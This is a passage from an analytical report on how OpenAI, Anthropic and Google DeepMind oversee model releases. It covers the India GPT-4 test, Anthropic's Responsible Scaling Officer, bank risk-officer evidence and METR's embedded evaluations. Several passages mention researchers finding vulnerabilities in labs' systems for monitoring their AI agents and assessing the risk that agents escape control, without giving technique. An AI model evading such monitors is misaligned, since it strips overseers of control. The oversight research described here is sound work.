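The committee also depends on how OpenAI organises its safety work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given the work to senior employees in other teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) includes OpenAI's denial in an update to the story. The newspaper and the company agree that different people now lead the work on different risks. According to OpenAI, they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, so the committee can still summon one person who oversees the work, but there may no longer be a single team that has studied a model as a whole.

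In October 2026 the committee received a letter from three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking information or sharing more with outsiders than their jobs allowed. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The letter gives one side of a personnel dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss. The three are more persuasive when they say they believe the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Part-time overseers rely on employees to volunteer bad news, and sudden dismissals without a full explanation are likely to make employees less willing to do so, whoever was at fault.

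The letter also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. The company began to do so on November 16, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work on site to evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These assessors have more time and equipment for checking evidence than the committee's members do, and they don't depend on OpenAI's managers for promotion. They would help the committee most if they could report to it directly, without management first deciding which findings it sees.

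## Safety officers and release boards staffed by company employees

Most of the people who judge whether a model is ready for release are employees, and the managers whose plans they review can usually reassign or dismiss them. They see far more of the evidence than a part-time director does, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms they are well informed. But they are less likely than a director to have the final decision, or any protection if they decide against their employer. Microsoft and OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google have each given such employees a say over releases, in quite different ways.

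### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

The Deployment Safety Board is a joint body through which Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to review powerful models before release. Microsoft described it to the British government for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The two companies had set up its processes in 2021 and had defined capability levels that would trigger a review. A model that reached one of these levels needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", such as Microsoft building it into a product. The review included assessing what the model could do.

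In theory, the joint board was better than a committee inside one company, because each partner could catch the other's mistakes. But both partners earned money from releases and employed the board's members. The board also had no control over the computers that ran the models.

In late 2022, months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on some Bing users in India, who didn't know which model they were talking to. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the magazine, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

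The test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it conceded that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. The separate claim that OpenAI advised against the test rests on The New Yorker's reporting.

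OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a board meeting of about six hours, during which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test. Windows Central also relays the claim that Altman attended the meeting without sharing the information, and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

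About a year after the India test, Microsoft cited GPT-4 to the British government as a model that had been through the joint review. The statement can be literally true, since a review did take place at some point, but readers would not have guessed from it that members of the public had used the model first. A company's description of its release process is weak evidence that the company followed it.

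The test was possible because Microsoft had a working copy of the model on its own servers. Engineers were supposed to wait for the board's approval, but nothing stopped them from switching the model on without it. The companies could have used a stronger safeguard, a technical lock that kept outside users from reaching a new model until someone from each company had entered an authorisation. Someone could still bypass such a lock, but they would know they were doing so, and the bypass would leave a record.

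Microsoft has faced no publicly known consequences from the missed review. It opened the new Bing to the public in February 2023. A review board that cannot penalise a breach depends on someone more senior to do so, and in this case the directors who might have done so had not been told.

### Disputes over which features needed approval

According to Hagey, OpenAI's directors were considering three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, and Altman told them that the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three. Helen Toner asked for proof and found an approval for only one.

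The next disagreement was about GPT-4 Turbo. In Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model didn't need to go to the safety board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. Sutskever's memo includes a secondhand version of this charge.

Altman has described his disputes with the directors as misunderstandings, which is at least possible here. "Approved" can mean a formal decision or an encouraging conversation, and rules about which changes to a model count as a new release are often unclear. The accounts also come largely from people who ended up wanting Altman gone. Still, documents could settle the dispute over the three features, because the board either recorded three approvals or did not. Toner's version is the more believable of the two because she says she looked for those records.

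In both disputes, an executive who wanted to release a model had a large say in whether the review board needed to see it, and directors relied on him to tell them the outcome. Companies could fix much of this with little effort by letting the review board decide what falls within its remit and having it keep a register of its decisions that any director can read without asking the chief executive.

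When OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, it made explicit that its internal reviewers were subordinate to its leadership. It stated that "Leadership is the decision-maker", ETV Bharat reported.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives more authority to a single employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, according to AI Productivity. The current policy, which took effect in July 2026, describes the post without naming its holder. Anthropic (2026) still listed that policy as the latest version on December 2.

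Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the officer six duties. The most important is to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The officer also checks whether major contracts fit the policy, proposes changes to it, interprets it where it is unclear, and handles reports of violations. Finally, the officer oversees how the company implements the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources, but this duty does not amount to authority over the budget.

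The officer and the chief executive make joint decisions mainly about the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the officer then receive the report and the colleagues' criticisms and make the final decision.

The policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would give the officer a veto. That veto would cover development as well as release, whereas the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is clear only for releases. A less generous reading is that the chief executive outranks the officer and can settle the matter as he would any other dispute with a subordinate.

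Even on a generous reading of the policy, the officer has a veto only while keeping the job. The policy commits Anthropic to having an officer, but doesn't set a fixed term or require the board's consent for a dismissal. A chief executive could respond to a veto by replacing the officer with someone more agreeable. Doing so would hurt the chief executive's standing with employees, because at least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report and many would understand what had happened.

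A co-founder is harder to push aside than a hired manager. Kaplan belongs to the company that holds the founders' special voting share, and dismissing him as an officer would not remove him from it. A successor hired from outside would not have this protection. The drawback is that a founder has a very large financial interest in the company's success. A founder who has worked closely with the chief executive for years also probably trusts him, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer who trusts management has less reason to investigate.

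### What goes to the board and the trust

Anthropic's directors and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about these decisions afterwards. Once the chief executive and the officer have approved a Risk Report, they must "promptly" share the report, their decisions and the internal criticisms with both bodies. A report needs the directors' and trustees' approval only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on comparisons with other developers.

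Timing limits how much any of these approvals can stop. Anthropic doesn't issue a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish one after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If Anthropic decides to start using such a model between reports, it must discuss in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable. By then, employees may have relied on the model for months. Day to day, the officer's approval is the only check in the policy that happens beforehand.

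Employees can also report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. At least one director must be able to receive complaints about the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, and prompt notice when the company confirms one that involves a material safety risk. OpenAI's directors learned of the India test only because an employee spoke up in a hallway, so a formal channel like this is worth having.

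The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board has had this role since Anthropic announced the policy in 2023. The trustees can't block a change themselves, but they choose most of the directors, who can. If the chief executive and the officer must both sign a proposal, the officer could decline to put a weaker policy to the board, although the directors could presumably ask for one on their own initiative.

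### How the officer's job changed with the policy

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since September 2023, and five of those revisions took effect between February and July 2026. Some improved oversight. For instance, the April 2026 revision let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. But overall, the revisions have replaced fixed rules with the judgment of the chief executive and the officer.

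The first version relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make a convincing case that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a fair scientific point, and an officer who can adapt the tests may well get better evidence. But directors lose some control when they receive a finished argument instead of approving a test before anyone knows the result. The same revision expanded the officer's duties.

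The largest change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic has dropped that unconditional promise, reasoning that a developer that paused alone might let less careful rivals set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to follow the industry-wide list on its own.

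Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. If it has built, or is about to build, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before continuing. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them. Judging whether either condition holds requires knowing what rivals are doing in secret, and Anthropic could easily conclude in good faith that the evidence was not clear enough.

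The officer now has more discretion, since the question is whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It's less obvious that the officer has more power, because people in weak positions usually do better when they can point to a rule. Under the old policy, an officer who wanted to stop a model could point to a missing safeguard and a written commitment to pause, whereas now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that the benefits don't justify the risks.

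The directors also learn of decisions later than they used to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the last version before the rewrite, required the chief executive and the officer to share a decision to proceed with the board and the trust before moving forward. They now do so after approving the report. Earlier notice would have given the trustees at least a chance to object before the company proceeded.

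That May 2025 version removed "sophisticated insiders", such as skilled employees who might steal a model, from the threats that Anthropic's next level of security had to withstand. Anthropic activated that level about a week later, for Claude Opus 4. The company argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main dangers at this level came from users getting round safeguards. That argument may be right, but the people who had to meet the standard proposed the change shortly before it applied to them, and the process gave no one outside the company's leadership a chance to test the argument first.

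In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these breaches had created no more than minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but the second is more serious than it sounds, because a test that fails to draw out an ability can make a dangerous model look safe. The current policy adds a roughly annual third-party review, but it covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

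In late November 2026 Anthropic showed that its management can stop a release when it wants to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported an announcement by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also delayed the training of the next model by at least six weeks. These are costly steps for a newly listed company. They are evidence of what Amodei is willing to do, but little evidence of whether the officer could make him do it. The policy already allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it saw fit, so Amodei can presumably end the pause he began.

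Sharma proposes rules that would make a safety officer's refusal harder to ignore. A company would name in advance who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and anyone who overrode it would have to record their reasons before the release. Before the company approved a launch, the finance chief would work out what a 90-day delay would cost. This last rule is useful because a company can accept a refusal much more easily if it has already planned for the lost revenue.

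### Google DeepMind's councils and Alphabet's votes

Google relies on groups of managers. According to its yearly report on responsible AI (Google, 2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Other reviewers check the many products built on those models. Above them is an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

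The Alphabet directors on the council matter because they are the only people in this arrangement whom Google's management doesn't employ. But Google describes the council as complementing the launch reviews and doesn't give it the power to approve or refuse a release, so the directors would probably have to act through Alphabet's board.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company handles severe risks. It uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, summarises the main rule as requiring a designated internal body to approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind can broadly deploy a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

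According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the version published in April 2026 also adds a section on governance and a lower set of thresholds, which trigger an assessment before a model reaches the critical level. The February 2025 version listed the bodies that might approve Google DeepMind's response to a dangerous capability, including its Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led. Legg had warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade. An internal council can therefore include people who care about more than shipping products, but its members report to the executives whose models they review.

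Those executives answer to Alphabet's board, which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can choose if they vote together. Alphabet has three classes of shares, with ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. Page and Brin, who are both directors, own most of the ten-vote shares and together hold a little over half of all the votes. This lets them replace any other director and, through the board, any executive. Alphabet has no counterpart to Anthropic's trustees or to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it is an ordinary company with no public benefit in its charter. Management, and ultimately Page and Brin, therefore decide how much power an internal council at Google has.

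### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never announced. DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking more autonomy within Google. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. DeepMind's leaders told staff that spring that the talks had ended without an agreement. Google kept full ownership, and a group made up mostly of its own executives was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

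DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. A subsidiary has only the independence its parent grants, and DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019, also needed its parent's money. The founders could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, but Google would have kept the computers, the patents and many of the staff. Their best opportunity was before the sale, when they could have refused to sign without a binding structure. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 went differently because two attorneys general could object to it. No public official had a comparable role in the talks between DeepMind and Google.

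Google had understandable reasons to refuse. It had paid for the laboratory and was covering its losses, and it would have given up control over technology it expected to need. A separation would be far harder today because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023, and the combined unit now builds the Gemini models that many Google products depend on.

### Evidence from chief risk officers at banks

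Nobody has measured whether safety officers make AI companies safer. The closest comparison with data is the chief risk officer at a bank, a senior employee who is supposed to stop colleagues from taking profitable but dangerous risks. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested hundreds of banks at once.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) uses the annual filings of just over 70 large, publicly listed US bank holding companies to build an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. Much of the index concerned whether the bank had a chief risk officer and what standing that person had, based on whether they were an executive, whether they were among the company's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also covered whether the directors on the risk committee had banking experience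 and how often the committee met.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer loans in default and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied 372 US banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors had significantly better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, though in most cases this meant smaller losses. The usual measures of good governance, such as the proportion of independent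 directors, mostly had no clear relationship with performance, and some had a negative one.

Neither study can rule out that cautious banks simply choose strong risk officers. Suppose that half of all banks are cautious and lose 10% of their value in a crisis, while the other half are reckless and lose 30%. Suppose also that 80% of cautious banks and 20% of reckless banks appoint a strong risk officer, and that the officers have no effect. Banks with strong officers would then lose 14% on average (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30) and the others 26%, a gap of 12 percentage points that the officers did not cause.

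Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself in different years, which removes constant differences in culture but not changes in culture. A new, more cautious chief executive might promote the risk officer and cut back on risky loans in the same year. The bias can also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a strong officer to manage it, which would hide some of the officer's real effect. Aebi and his colleagues studied a single crisis, so they had less opportunity to separate the officer's effect from the bank's.

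Other evidence suggests that merely creating the post can increase risk-taking. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), a study of 157 large US banks by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, riskier kinds of derivatives. One explanation it offers is that trading-desk managers policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk. This is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's results, because their index mostly measures the officer's rank and pay and the quality of the risk committee. A weak officer may be worse than none if colleagues become less careful because the post exists.

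### What carries over to AI companies

The finding about reporting lines is probably the most useful for AI companies because its mechanism isn't specific to banking. Directors who hear about risks only through the chief executive learn what the chief executive chooses to tell them. OpenAI's directors complained of this, and the India test is a clear example.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The banking studies measured losses to the banks' own shareholders, who want to avoid them. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company, so the company has less reason to want a strong safety officer, who might reduce that harm but also lower its returns. Banks can also estimate risks from long records of defaults, while an AI safety officer often has to judge a danger that has never occurred. A bank's risk officer can point to regulators with the power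 to examine and restrict the bank, whereas a safety officer at an AI company mostly has to rely on the company's own policy.

By the standards of the banking index, Anthropic's officer does well on rank, since both Kaplan and McCandlish were founders, but less well on reporting line. Except for complaints about breaches, the directors receive the officer's conclusions together with the chief executive's, after the two have agreed. An officer who lost an argument with the chief executive would have no stated right to present their case to the board's safety and risk committee.

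Bank regulators already have rules for this situation. The US Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended in 2015 that banks dismiss a chief risk officer only with prior approval from the board or its risk committee, and that they generally disclose the dismissal publicly. Anthropic could adopt both rules by amending its policy, and Google could do the same for whoever chairs its Launch Review forum. The rules would prevent a chief executive from quietly dismissing a safety officer, but they would not give the officer final authority over releases.

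## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and the right to see internal evidence

A company's safety officer sees most of the evidence but depends on the company for a job, while its independent directors don't depend on management but mostly see what management sends them. Outside evaluators could combine access with independence, since they examine internal evidence without being employees and can tell the public what they think of it. The best-documented case is the 2026 work at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR learned things that nobody could have worked out from public information, but Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence METR could publish, and METR had no power to stop anything.

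### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's records

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, a company may improve them faster than anyone can check them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews with employees. Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model.

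Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's own records of what they could do. In a separate project in March 2026, closer to a true audit, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

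### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

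METR's access made a difference to the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, without a lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. METR could put them on the same timeline as the released ones because it knew when each had become available to most of Anthropic's employees.

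Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In informal polls, however, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR sensibly gave these answers little weight, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

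AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The report left out that this applied only to well-specified tasks. The omission matters because much of research is deciding what to try next, which benchmarks measure poorly.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded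 that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same argument. Brinsa describes him as the Responsible Scaling Officer in November 2026, although he had handed over that post in 2024. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

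There is a good reason for the redactions, since a detailed public account of how to double the pace of AI research would help every other laboratory do it, which is the opposite of what METR wants. But withholding these details also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a particular redaction.

But the argument applies only to publication. Anthropic's directors and trustees are not competitors, and neither is a government agency that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A congressional committee could read the evidence without publishing it and, unlike METR, can compel a company to hand over documents.

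Redactions mattered much less in an earlier project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted otherwise. That project assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would slip out of their control. The later one examined how a company makes progress, a much more commercially sensitive subject. A right to redact does the most damage when the secrets are most valuable. As AI takes over more of AI research, more of the evidence about safety will also be evidence about competitive advantage.

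### What METR could do when it disagreed

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least twice. The first time was over the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on an employee survey that was too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR reviewed those too. METR kept its original review public, so readers can still see its criticisms of the original report.

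The second disagreement was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that the work had sped up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, as Brinsa describes, also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

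Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a summary of its central estimate, but it gave readers a more reassuring picture than the company had. Nobody outside could have known this without access to the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy seemed to have been crossed already.

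METR published both documents on November 5. Five days later, in an amendment to its S-1 filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic had its own data and may have been heading for the same conclusion. Anthropic also avoided conceding METR's point about the July models.

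METR's review came almost four months after July 15, far too late to help if the July models had been dangerous. METR could withhold its agreement, explain why, and tell readers where evidence was missing, but it could not publish the evidence, make Anthropic apply the threshold, or delay the use of a model while the two sides argued.

### The promises of September 2026

While METR was still at work, Anthropic promised to make this kind of access routine. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators embedded in the company. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic grants outside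 evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent, a stronger word than Amodei's "ongoing".

Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei explained the change by admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The dispute over the August report illustrates this well.

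Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said only that the direction was right and that the details still needed work.

Both companies have since started. On September 18 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, said that METR's employee-like access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's first embedded assessors began in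 November. A month earlier, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which they too found new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's publication terms resemble those of the eleven-week assessment. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company cannot veto METR's conclusions but can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

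### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It can afford this because donors and other funders committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. By contrast, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

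Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator holds no equity in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose more than Anthropic's business if it issued a frightening report about a leading model.

Unpaid evaluators can have conflicts too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

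This is a fair standard to aim for, but it would be hard to meet today because few people can judge this evidence and many of them know one another. METR's record is also evidence against the idea that it is too friendly to criticise Anthropic. Gyges has a stronger argument that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has at its own discretion. METR needs Anthropic's permission to do this work, even though it doesn't need Anthropic's money.

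### Three legal positions

A director, an evaluator with a contract, and someone whom management has chosen to brief might all read the same internal test results, but their legal positions are very different.

| | Director of a Delaware company | Evaluator with a contract | Person briefed at management's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Section 220 of the Delaware Code | The agreement with the company | Management's goodwill |
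| What they can see | Company records relevant to a director's work | Whatever the agreement covers | Whatever management shows them |
| Who can go to court over a refusal | The director | The evaluator, if the agreement is binding and the refusal breaches it | Nobody |
| Freedom to publish | Very little, because directors owe the company confidentiality | As agreed; METR can publish its conclusions but must accept redactions | Depends on any promise of secrecy |
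| How access ends | The director leaves the board | As the agreement provides | Management stops the briefings |

The director has by far the strongest claim. If the company refuses to open its records, the director can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to order it to, and the company has to prove that the director's purpose is improper. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered". The main exceptions concern legal advice. For example, a board can openly set up a special committee whose lawyers' advice stays hidden from the other directors.

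Any of the three directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for METR's unredacted findings and would very probably get them. But the right covers records, and a director probably could not use it to run new tests on a model. Directors also have to know what to ask for, which was the difficulty for OpenAI's board in 2023. Only directors have this right, so Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who observe OpenAI Group's board but are not members, have to rely on the terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general.

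An evaluator has fewer rights it can enforce. If Anthropic broke a binding agreement by blocking METR's conclusions, METR could sue. But courts usually award money for a broken contract, and a nonprofit that charged nothing would have little financial loss to show. If the agreement let Anthropic end the access, ending it would not be a breach. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and a lawsuit against one company could make the others more cautious about letting it in. Members of the public have no contract, so they could not sue if a company quietly dropped its promise.

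Anthropic's trustees fall between the first two positions, because an agreement entitles them to ask for information and to receive notice of some decisions. A safety committee that receives the usual briefings is much closer to the third, unless its members insist on their rights as directors.

### Whether information is enough

There is a good case that all other powers depend on information. A board that can dismiss the chief executive, or a committee that can halt a release, will use that power badly or not at all if it doesn't know what is happening. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this view. Many people can also use the same information at once. METR's assessment was available to Anthropic's directors, its new shareholders, members of Congress and the staff of rival companies, some of whom have powers that METR lacks.

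Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that an outsider who can only ask, warn or publish does not control anything. They accept that embedded evaluators are a good step but object to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. A bank doesn't choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with a desk at the company and a right to publish can't give orders or enforce them, and may finish the audit after the training run is over.

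They would have a pooled fund pay the evaluators and would write a complaints process into the contract. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive would have the power to stop a short list of actions. They point out that this doesn't have to wait for legislation. New York's banks did something similar by agreement before the United States had a central bank, letting their clearing house inspect them and suspend or expel those that failed.

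The evidence from Anthropic supports parts of both arguments. METR's reviews led Anthropic to plan changes to one report and exposed misleading emphasis in another, so publication has some effect. Less than a month after METR's assessment, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run, but he had been calling for a slower pace since September, and there is no sign that METR's findings changed his mind. All the known effects are on what Anthropic wrote, and there is no known case of the company training, using or releasing a model differently because an evaluator objected.

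Anthropic could close much of the gap without giving evaluators a veto. It could guarantee that METR's unredacted findings go straight to the board's safety and risk committee, as soon as METR has them and before management comments. METR has the time and skill to find such evidence, and the directors already have the right to see it and, with enough votes, the power to act on it. The findings would stay inside the company, so fear of helping competitors would be no reason to refuse.

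### Government evaluators

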